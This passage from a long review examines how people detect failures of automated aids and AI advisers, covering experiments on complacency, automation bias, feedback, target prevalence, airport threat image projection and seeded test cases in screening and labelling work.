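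The 43% error rate is about twice the 20% in the later experiment, although people in both had experienced no earlier aid failures. The 95% interval for the 43% runs from 29% to 58%, so chance might explain some of the gap. The later students also had an extra practice day and had to pass a test before taking part. The measured error rate at a first failure can therefore vary between experiments, even in one laboratory with one simulated spacecraft.

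### Trust and checking after a failure

Reichenbach and colleagues tracked trust and checking in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. Students rated the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end.

Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the critical failure to slightly below its starting level. Among students who received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning, trust dropped immediately and was still low after five correct diagnoses. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The second failure reduced it again, but by less than the first.

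A delta-rule learner would show a similar imbalance. With a learning rate of 0.03, a learner who believes that an aid is 97% reliable needs about 22 correct answers from the aid to return to that belief after one failure. Trust ratings are not estimates of reliability, so the similarity is only rough.

Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the other group. This gap did not narrow significantly over the four blocks, even as trust recovered. A single running estimate of reliability can't easily explain this, because the gap in checking should then have narrowed as trust recovered. Perhaps the failure led students to adopt a rule, such as "always open every reading", that did not depend on how much they trusted the aid.

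Students who never saw a failure also didn't check significantly less as the successes accumulated. The growing complacency that the theory predicts may take more than two hours to appear, at least among students who have just spent days learning to check. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory studies have only a few hours to reproduce effects that develop over months or years at work.

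A trust questionnaire is a poor way to find out whether participants have recovered from an earlier failure, because their ratings may be back to normal while they are still checking more carefully than someone who has never seen the aid fail.

### Learning about one kind of failure

One failure may make people suspicious of everything an aid does, or only of the function that failed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 23 engineering students and an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. They told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. Students received feedback after each training unit, so the second group knew about the misses.

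In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The percentages imply eight of ten students and two of eleven, so the 95% intervals are wide (about 49% to 94% and 5% to 48%), but the difference is still hard to attribute to chance.

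When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned students made an omission error, against 18% of the others. The warned students had learned about as much from one miss during the test as the other group had from two misses in training. Averaging over both test misses would have given the warned group an error rate of about 53%, which is far from its rate on either one.

At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. This was the aid's first wrong diagnosis but not its first failure, since every student had already worked through at least two misses. Apparently, the misses had made students watch the system more closely while the alarm was off but had not made them doubt the aid when the alarm was on.

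The students' behaviour before the failures fits this account. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the warned group. Once the aid offered a diagnosis, both groups checked only about 60% of the relevant readings. With so few students, a moderate reduction in commission errors could have gone undetected. But Bahner and colleagues report that a 2006 experiment from the same laboratory found the opposite pattern, in which wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly but not to monitor more closely between alarms.

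If people learn about each kind of failure separately, a user who has seen an aid fail many times can still be unprepared for a particular kind of failure. With the earlier aid, which raised 99 false alarms for every miss, a user's first miss could be almost as surprising as if the aid had never failed. Seeding false alarms in an experiment would not prepare participants for misses the way seeding misses would, so the total number of earlier failures would be a poor guide to what participants expect.

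The kind of failure also matters when people have not yet seen the aid fail. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people several trials with a perfect aid in another process-control simulation. The aid then gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. Missing advice mainly slowed people down, and it reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses much less than wrong advice did.

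That contrasts with the 80% omission rate in the spacecraft simulation, but the two tasks may have made different demands on participants. People who know there is a fault can see that the aid has stopped helping when it gives no advice, whereas people who get no alarm have no obvious reason to look for a fault. A failure in which the aid gives no output can therefore be either easy or very hard to notice.

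Despite explicit warnings, people who had only been warned about failures were much more vulnerable to them than people who had experienced them. The warnings may still have helped, since neither experiment included a group without one. Experiencing a real failure also lets people practise noticing it and dealing with the consequences. Manual training had already taught these students what the faults looked like, so the benefit of experience probably came more from expecting a failure than from learning to recognize one.

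### Unexpected events in flight simulators

Studies of pilots included many more people, but they usually tested responses to hazards or equipment faults rather than to wrong advice from an aid. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones.

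| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first | Missed when it was a later one |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the instrument panel | 41% | 41% |

The whole difference came from events outside the window. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots bring expectations from real flying, where something unusual on the instrument panel is more common than an obstacle ahead. The first warning light in the simulator would therefore not be the first the pilot had seen. This explanation is plausible but after the fact. Wickens and colleagues found the lack of a difference surprising and suspected that the studies being compared differed in other ways.

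Their suspicion was reasonable, because many studies supplied only first events or only later ones, so the comparison is partly between different pilots, simulators and tasks. Studies that used a "highway-in-the-sky" display, which draws the planned route on the instrument panel as a path through the air, also supplied a disproportionate share of the first events outside the window. This display tends to hold pilots' attention inside the cockpit, and pilots missed 55% of these events with it and 33% without it. If 33% is the fairer figure, the gap in miss rates between first and later outside events shrinks from 27 percentage points to about 10, although some of the later events may also have involved the display.

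Another difficulty is that the researchers pooled the studies by dividing total misses by total events, so large studies counted for more. For example, if one study had one miss in five events and another had 30 in 50, the pooled rate would be 31 in 55, or 56%, while a simple average of the two rates would be 40%. This makes good use of the data, but a single large study with an easy or difficult event can dominate the result. The significance tests also treated every event as independent, even though one pilot could contribute several later events.

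Wickens and colleagues compared the pooled rates with a computer model of where pilots look. In the model, attention goes to places that stand out, are easy to reach with the eyes, matter to the task or seem likely to show something new. An event counts as missed if the simulated eye doesn't land on it within 7.5 seconds. They set the last factor, expectancy, to zero for a first event and slightly higher for a later one. The observed gap between the miss rates for first and later events was 2.7 times as large as the model predicted.

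They offer two explanations. A first event may affect people in a way that a small change in expectancy doesn't capture, or the highway-in-the-sky display may have inflated the gap. The model predicts a gap of about 10 percentage points, close to what remains after the rough allowance for the display, so the second explanation may be enough on its own.

Hooey and colleagues also treat the lower miss rate for later events as the benefit of forewarning, and suggest reminding pilots where particular hazards are likely. But the figures compare first events with later ones, so they measure what pilots learn from an event rather than from a reminder. Warnings seem to have done little to protect the students in the spacecraft simulation, so a reminder could easily reduce misses by less than the pooled figures suggest.

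### When an experienced user meets another failure

First-failure rates apply most directly to new users, who have never seen the aid fail. It is less clear which rates apply to experienced users. Someone who handles 50 cases a day with an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases will meet a failure about once every 20 working days. After a year, a new failure is no longer that person's first, but it is not much like the tenth failure in an afternoon either, because the failures come weeks apart.

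The rate that applies to such a user depends on how long the effect of a failure lasts. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, more careful checking lasted through 20 correct diagnoses over about two hours. If it also lasts through 1,000 correct answers and a month of ordinary work, experienced users should perform more like the students who had seen an earlier failure. If it fades within days, users will respond to each new failure almost as they did to the first. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

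More time with a reliable aid is unlikely to substitute for experiencing its failures, because the aid is almost always right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both problems, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice can't overcome it.

The choice between the first-failure rate and the later-failure rate is easier when the aid is extremely reliable, because nearly every failure will be the user's first. A person who handles 50 cases a day for a 40-year career will see about 440,000 cases. If the aid fails once in 10 million cases, fewer than one user in 20 will ever encounter a failure, and nearly all of those who do will encounter only one.

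## Experiments with AI advice and computer-aided detection

An alarm system is silent most of the time, so the monitoring experiments mainly measured omission errors. An AI adviser usually gives an answer in every case, and when the answer is wrong, the user risks a commission error. People seem to adjust to how often an AI adviser is wrong if they learn the right answers afterwards, but hardly at all if they don't. This evidence comes from aids that failed often, since even the most reliable one in these experiments was wrong in about 5% of cases.

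### Willingness to use a fallible tool

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, each participant watched ten demonstrations of the AI tool and guessed before seeing each result whether it would succeed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

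The bids fell as errors became more common, but by less than the errors justified. Under the bidding rules, the best bid was whatever the chance was worth to the bidder. Someone who expected the tool to fail as often as it did in the demonstrations, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. That is a drop of 20 cents between one error and five, but the actual drop was six cents. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered their bids regardless of what they thought of the tool.

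These bids measure willingness to use the tool, not the conditional error rate. Participants never had to decide whether a particular diagram was right. Someone who bids less for an unreliable tool might still accept its next wrong answer, and employees don't get to bid on a tool their employer has already bought.

### Following an adviser with a known record

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this more directly in experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, an older OpenAI model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to argue for. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none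 of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

The table shows how many students ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Right answers shown after each question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
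| Third (conversations only) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third (conversations only) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about, and the adviser's answer was right for about half of the students. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. The third experiment's percentages are therefore conditional error rates for commission errors. The third experiment also randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two were run at different times. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.

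Feedback lowered the error rate among students with the bad adviser but raised it among those with the good one. After the good adviser had been right four times, 67% of students who had received feedback followed its first wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Each group had at least 39 people, so a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers tends to start high and fall when people see mistakes, but these figures suggest that it can also grow. It had little room to grow in the first two experiments, because students followed the adviser so readily on questions they were unsure about.

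*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Fysh and Bindemann had people judge whether two photographs showed the same face. After a round in which the AI was always right and they got feedback, participants relied on it more and made more errors when it was later wrong. A workplace that promptly confirms its aid's successes could therefore make its staff worse at catching a rare failure.

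Frequency alone does not explain the difference between 67% and 21%, because the good adviser's wrong answer was its first failure, while the bad adviser's was its fifth in a row. The advisers' records were also extreme. An adviser that is always wrong on two-choice questions is as useful as one that is always right, since the user can pick the other answer. Users could not exploit a real aid that way, and they would need far more than four cases to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% rate.

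In the third experiment, about half of the 420 students got only a one-line hint, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a wrong hint when earlier hints had been right, and 6% did when those hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. People can therefore learn from an adviser's record without a conversation, although a conversation makes the advice much more persuasive.

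### How missing feedback hides the failure rate

Someone who never learns the right answers has to judge an aid by how often its answers seem wrong. If they count every answer they reject as a failure, then:

apparent failure rate = *p* × (share of wrong answers rejected) + (1 − *p*) × (share of right answers rejected)

Here *p* is the aid's true failure rate. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rejected about 47% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones when the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions. The table applies those percentages to aids with different failure rates.

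| True failure rate | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 17.3% |
| 0.1% | 17.0% |

The gap between failure rates of 50% and 10% shrinks from 40 percentage points to 12, and an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases looks almost the same as one that fails once in 100. People who could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all would see the same failure rate in every row. Feedback removes the problem because it shows which answers were wrong.

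An experiment that withholds feedback and finds no effect from the frequency of seeded failures may therefore show only that participants couldn't tell how often the aid failed. Their error rates would then depend mostly on their prior beliefs about the aid. Such an experiment could be a fair guide to a workplace where staff also get no feedback, even if the two failure rates are very different. However, participants would need to start with roughly the same beliefs about the aid as the staff, which seems unlikely for students who have just started using it.

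People bring existing beliefs about AI to experiments. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a deliberately wrong grade and were told that either a colleague or an AI had given it. Teachers were less likely to correct an unduly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI, but they corrected lenient grades at similar rates either way. The researchers didn't vary how often the grades were wrong, so the difference came entirely from the label.

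### Signs of failure without feedback

In 2021 Pescetelli and Yeung found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without being shown the right answers. People trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works well when people are usually right themselves. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing early questions so that every student had been wrong on half of them and the adviser disagreed on half. Skilled workers are right much more often than that, so they should learn more about an aid from its disagreement. The complete lack of adjustment in the second experiment may therefore be close to a worst case.

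Without feedback, the students still rated the adviser that had always been right as making fewer mistakes than the others, with an average of 3.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0. However, they didn't act on this difference on the last question.

Kokje and colleagues report that in a 2023 face-matching experiment by Carragher and Hancock, participants relied less on a poor AI than on a much more accurate one, even though they were not told how accurate either was. In face-matching experiments without an aid, Papesh and Goldinger gave participants feedback and found that they missed more mismatched faces when mismatches were rare. Two other teams gave no feedback and found no effect of mismatch rarity on accuracy. This fits findings in visual search, where feedback also seems to strengthen the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

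People can also notice a failure because the advice is implausible. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, had 46 people in the UK diagnose fictional patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI tool. Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two versions of the tool. One version was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and so diagnosed dengue far too often. The experimenters chose the cases so that each version was wrong on exactly half of them.

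When participants were right at first and the AI disagreed, they accepted its wrong advice about 42% of the time with the balanced version and 25% with the dengue-prone one. Both versions failed equally often, so the difference must come from the type of error. Participants knew that dengue was very rare in Europe, and a tool that kept diagnosing it must have looked suspect. They also became much less willing to accept its correct advice, switching to it only 12% of the time when they were wrong at first, compared with 55% for the balanced version.

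Participants' distrust of the dengue-prone version didn't fully protect them from its influence. As they worked with it, they chose dengue more often even before seeing its advice. If an aid's mistakes gradually change its users' own judgement, they will disagree with it less often and lose one of their few signs that it is failing.

### Stated accuracy and rare mismatches

An employer could try to keep people alert by understating an aid's reliability. Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of stated accuracy on 94 people, who judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. In one block they had no help. In the other three they saw predictions from the same AI, labelled as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The AI's true accuracy was about 93% throughout, and participants got no feedback.

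Based on the fitted model, a typical participant would have erred on about 27% of the pairs the AI got wrong when the label showed 95%, 21% when it showed 70% and 20% when it showed no figure. This pattern is consistent with the theory that people require more evidence to override an aid they think is reliable. But the difference between the 95% and 70% labels was not significant on these pairs, and each participant saw only three or four AI errors per block.

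The shift was also smaller than the signal detection model predicts. Participants were right on about 92% of typical pairs without help, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.8. Someone with that ability who believed the labels and tried to minimize mistakes would accept about 14% of the AI's errors at a stated accuracy of 70% and 36% at 95%. The model's estimates for these participants moved by six percentage points instead of 22. They may have only half believed the labels, or been conservative about probabilities, as people usually are.

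In a second experiment, 78 new participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Mismatches are the targets in an identity check, so this changed the target prevalence. The AI was wrong on three pairs in every block, which kept its overall failure prevalence at 7.5%. Participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare, but neither their overall accuracy nor the effect of wrong predictions changed significantly.

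The experiment provides little evidence on whether people miss more of an AI's failures when failures are rare. The block with the fewest mismatches contained only two, and the AI got one of them wrong. An unusually easy or difficult pair of faces could therefore determine the block's result, especially as the experimenters could not rotate the pairs between blocks. Participants also received no feedback, and nobody told them how common mismatches were or how accurate the AI was.

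### Hidden defects after a visible failure

People who supervise a software agent get some feedback from automatic tests, but code can pass the tests and still be wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed a test, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it passed every test but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

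Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 61%. After 79% of those misses, they were still confident in the finished code, with a rating of four or five out of five.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that pattern is real, a failure makes people careful for only minutes. An experiment with a failure every few cases would therefore keep its participants careful throughout, while real users would almost never be that careful.

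The result is only suggestive. Just six people supplied the 11 tasks, and the tasks varied enormously in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants resolving the defect in each. The gap remained statistically significant when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty (*p* = 0.020), but they found it after seeing no overall benefit from a visible failure. Participants resolved 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round of three tasks and 40% of those that came after it. (The two subgroups actually add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the counts seems to be off by one.)

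Fading vigilance also doesn't explain why detection was as low as 9%. If a visible failure raised detection and the effect then wore off, detection should have returned to about 39%. Either a correct task straight after a failure makes people unusually complacent, which is possible, or much of the gap is due to chance and the particular people and tasks.

Explicit feedback may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They had resolved 28% of the hidden defects in that round and resolved 51% in the next, though their confidence barely changed. The experimenters varied which tasks came in which round, so easier tasks are an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but participants also had more practice by the second round.

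### Computer-aided detection when cancers are rarer

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on medical images. To study how it affects the search for cancer, Melina Kunar trained people with no medical background to find a few distinctive masses in mammograms. According to the summary of her 2017 study in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), people missed few cancers that the software marked. When the software left a cancer unmarked or marked the wrong place, they missed more cancers than people who worked without it. Kunar reported in 2022 that people missed fewer cancers if they examined the image themselves before the marks appeared.

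In the 2023 experiments, Kunar and Watson tested whether a warning could reduce this reliance. Half the participants read that the marks were very helpful, and the other half read that the marks could lead people to miss cancers. This mild warning made no difference. A second group of 40 people read stronger messages telling them either to use the marks or to ignore them because they were often incorrect. Those told to ignore the marks missed fewer cancers when a mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a mark appeared on a healthy image.

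A third experiment used the same strong messages but lowered the share of images with cancer from 50% to 10%. As before, the software marked the cancer correctly in 60% of images with cancer, marked the wrong place in 20%, and left 20% unmarked. It also still put a false mark on 25% of healthy images. The overall share of images on which the software failed changed because the mix of images was different.

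| | 50% of images had cancer | 10% of images had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Software failed to mark the cancer correctly | 20% of images | 4% of images |
| Software marked a healthy image | 12.5% of images | 22.5% of images |
| Marks that were on a cancer | 57% | 20% |
| Unmarked images that had cancer | 21% | 3% |

In the third experiment, people told to ignore the marks again raised fewer false alarms, but they no longer missed significantly fewer cancers. Kunar and Watson suggest that the warning was too weak to overcome the low-prevalence effect. Cancers that the software missed were also five times rarer as a share of all images, so participants had less reason to look for them. Both explanations predict the same result, so the experiment can't separate them.

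The second experiment gave only weak evidence that the warning reduced misses. The reduction was just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the Bayes factor was about 2, meaning that the data were only twice as likely if the warning worked as if it didn't. The third experiment also used different people, and it had five times as many images, so boredom could have affected its results. Participants received no feedback, so they would have had trouble learning how often the marks were wrong in either experiment.

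Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, varied target prevalence but kept the aid's overall reliability at 95%. Their 56 participants judged whether a bar was short or long, and the bar turned green or red to show the aid's recommendation. Long bars made up 50% of trials for some participants and 10% for others. Everyone learned after each trial whether they had been right.

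People were more reluctant to answer "long" when long bars were rare. Their criterion *c* averaged 0.57, compared with 0.02 when half of the bars were long, and the aid did not noticeably reduce this bias. The aid raised average *d′* from 1.73 without help to 1.96, or to 2.14 if the display also had a line at the halfway point between typical short and long bars. These gains are modest compared with the *d′* of about 3.3 that people would have had by always copying an aid that was right on 95% of both kinds of bar.

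Part of the reason may be that people were too impatient to wait for the recommendation, which the bar gave by changing colour after a random delay averaging about 0.68 seconds. People who rarely saw long bars answered in 0.46 seconds on average, by which time the recommendation would have appeared on only about half of the trials. When half the bars were long, people took 0.74 seconds, and it would have appeared on about two thirds. Rare targets thus seem to have made people use the aid less often, which would lower commission errors but also lose much of the aid's benefit.

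### How rare the failures were

| Experiment | Share of cases in which the aid failed | Cases per person | Feedback | What participants heard about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | 10%, 30% or 50% | 10 demonstrations | Yes | Summary of the errors they had seen |
| Jones and colleagues, first | 0%, 50% or 100% of the first four | 5 | Yes | "May not always be correct" |
| Jones and colleagues, second | 0%, 50% or 100% of the first four | 5 | No | "May not always be correct" |
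| Jones and colleagues, third | 0% or 100% of the first four | 5 | Half of participants | No figure |
| Kokje and colleagues, first | 7% | 144 with AI | No | 95%, 70% or unknown |
| Kokje and colleagues, second | 7.5% | 120 | No | Nothing |
| Von Felten and colleagues | 50% | 120 | None reported | No figure reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 67% | 6 | Tests, and results after each round | Tests covered only basic functions |
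| Kunar and Watson, first and second | 32.5% | 400 or 200 | No | Praise or a warning |
| Kunar and Watson, third | 26.5% | 1,000 | No | Praise or a warning |
| Kneeland and colleagues | 5% | About 800 with the aid | Yes | No figure reported |

None of these experiments had an overall failure rate below 1%, but one type of failure in the bar-length experiment may have been rarer than that. If the aid was wrong equally often on short and long bars, it called a long bar short on only 0.5% of trials when long bars were rare, or about four times per person. Kneeland and colleagues analysed speed, sensitivity and criterion across all trials, but did not separately analyse the answers people gave when the aid was wrong.

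Only Jones and colleagues varied both the adviser's record and feedback and then measured how many people followed a wrong answer. None of the experiments compared an aid that fails in 1% of cases with one that fails in 0.1%, or gave people hundreds of confirmed right answers before the first wrong one. Four confirmed right answers raised the commission error rate from 38% to 67%, but these experiments can't show whether more would push it towards 100% or whether it would soon level off.

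## Test cases inserted into real work

Laboratory participants have rarely used an aid for more than a few hours, while people at work may have seen it succeed thousands of times. An employer can measure how these experienced users respond to failures by inserting cases with known answers into their ordinary work. But each inserted case can lead them to expect more failures, which changes the error rate the employer wanted to measure.

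Most of the evidence comes from studies that insert targets, such as pictures of bombs, into the tasks of people who work without an automated aid, so it applies best to omission errors.

### Threat image projection

The best-studied programme of this kind is threat image projection (TIP), in which an airport X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed a similar suggestion for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

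Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how TIP worked at one European airport. The software drew on two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each and placed a random picture at a random position in 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%. When a screener suspected a threat and pressed a button, a message immediately revealed whether it was a projection. If so, the screener inspected the bag again without the added picture; otherwise, staff searched the bag or tested it for traces of explosive. Screeners also get a message when they miss a projection, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005).

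Airports use TIP partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. If one bag in 10 million contained a real bomb and TIP projected a threat image into 2.9% of bags, screeners would encounter 290,000 projected threats for every real bomb.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners typically detect about 80% to 90% of projections. A high hit rate can come from good eyesight and training, or from pressing the button often. TIP for cabin baggage can't separate these, because it records an alarm the same way whether the screener saw a real knife or a harmless hairdryer. Among the 333 cabin-baggage screeners whom Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the rate of alarms without a projection ranged from 0% to 19%. Some systems for checked baggage avoid this problem by showing stored images of whole bags, half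 of them harmless in that study, so airports can also measure false alarms.

Projections can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and estimated that 34% of the airport's projections had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems probably inflate the hit rate only a little. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) later tested 83 screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, and found that threats were easier to detect when they lay at an odd angle to the objects around them. They calculated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

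### Comparing projections with covert tests

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint without the screeners' knowledge. Buser and colleagues compared about 1.2 million projections over four years with 1,184 covert tests at the same airport. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for projections. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that someone who detects 90% of projections would detect 90% of real threats.

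TIP scores were more useful for comparing screeners. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% pass rate to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Covert tests varied greatly in difficulty, and the odds of passing the most complex ones were about an eighth of those for the simplest, so the gap between the two hit rates shouldn't be attributed to prevalence. Both rates also come from screeners who saw a projected threat in about one bag in 35. Even the 79% therefore doesn't show what share of weapons they would find if the airport switched TIP off, which might well be lower. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at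 airports that adopted TIP compared with those that didn't, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Covert tests can be misleading too. *Covert Testing*, from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes the local tests with inert bombs that the agency uses alongside TIP. In 2016 GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated TSA's covert-test data probably overstated screeners' performance. TSA was still looking for the cause. Screeners may have learned to recognize the testers, for instance. TSA's covert-test results are secret, and GAO left them out of a public report in 2017, so outsiders can't compare them with TIP scores.

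### Bursts of targets and scattered probes

Laboratory experiments show more directly how inserted targets affect the detection of other targets. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the bursts of frequent targets that Wolfe's group tested in 2007. Volunteers searched 1,000 luggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a weapon. The experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images with feedback among these, and half of the images in each burst contained a weapon. The bursts raised the overall share with a weapon from 2% to about 16%.

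Volunteers' miss rate was then no higher in the 2% images than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity stayed about the same. In later studies of baggage screeners and cytologists, bursts improved sensitivity as well. The benefit wears off over a few dozen images, so an employer would have to repeat the bursts often.

Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the extra targets would work as well. Their 102 students searched for a letter T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block where half contained a T or scattered throughout as "probes" that all contained one. Both arrangements helped students find more of the other Ts, and false alarms remained rare.

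In their next experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every probe contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. An employer that seeds only one kind of aid failure could likewise leave its staff unprepared for other kinds. In the spacecraft simulation, experience with missed alarms did not prepare students for wrong diagnoses.

Probes also helped without feedback. In an experiment with 81 students, detection of the letter used in most of the probes rose from 71% to 79%, and the benefit did not depend significantly on whether students got feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. Withholding the results alone therefore can't keep a test from affecting an employer's staff, who will still notice some of the inserted cases.

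### Catch trials in simulated breast screening

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe tested whether a single reader could do better if the time saved was used for catch trials, which are added images that always contain a target. Volunteers, mostly students, searched for a faint letter T in visual noise. In a second experiment, other volunteers searched for fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours.

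Targets appeared in 4% of the test images. Adding catch trials raised the share of all images with targets to 44%, which would take about seven catch trials for every ten test images. Volunteers knew why the catch trials were there and got feedback only on them.

In both experiments, the odds were about nine to one that the catch-trial procedure had the higher hit rate. But with the fuzzy discs, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity showed no sign of improvement. With the letters, the evidence for better sensitivity was weak, at odds of about three to one. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

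Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in sensitivity. The procedures also differed in more than prevalence. Under the catch-trial procedure, a target counted as found if either of two reviewers agreed with the reader, and this lenient rule would by itself raise both hits and false alarms. The experiments therefore compare two complete screening procedures and can't isolate the effect of the catch trials.

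### Known images on a labelling platform

A larger experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users judge whether images of white blood cells showed a "blast", a cancerous cell. The users worked without advice from an aid.

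Two thirds of the images stood in for the real work. Blasts made up 20% of these for everyone, and users got no feedback on them. The other third were known images with feedback, and only these counted towards the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the known images for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave the probability of a blast on a slider. Each of the four combinations of blast rate and answer format had 67 to 75 users.

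When 20% of the known images showed blasts, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the work images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the normal cells. When half of the known images showed blasts, users missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The share of blasts in the work images stayed the same, so the known images must have caused the change.

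They could have done so in at least two ways. The extra blasts raised the overall share of images showing blasts from 20% to 30%, so users may have come to expect more of them. Users also couldn't tell beforehand which images counted towards a prize, so the best way to win was to judge every image as if half of them showed blasts. Airports that reward or penalize screeners for their TIP hit rates create a similar incentive, except that those screeners also gain by raising more alarms regardless of how common threats are.

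### Recalibrating probability judgements

Asking for probabilities did little to reduce individual misses, but it helped when Epping and colleagues combined the answers of nine people. A "40% likely" adds more to an average than a flat "no". They also adjusted the probabilities with this formula:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = α × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β

Here *p* is the stated probability and *q* is the adjusted one. The number α stretches or compresses the differences between judgements, and β moves them all up or down. The procedure had four steps:

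1. For each user, find the α and β that make the adjusted answers fit the truth best on the known images.
2. Apply that user's α and β to all of their answers.
3. For each image, average the adjusted answers of nine randomly chosen users.
4. Find a new α and β that make these averages fit the truth on the known images, and apply them to the averages for the work images.

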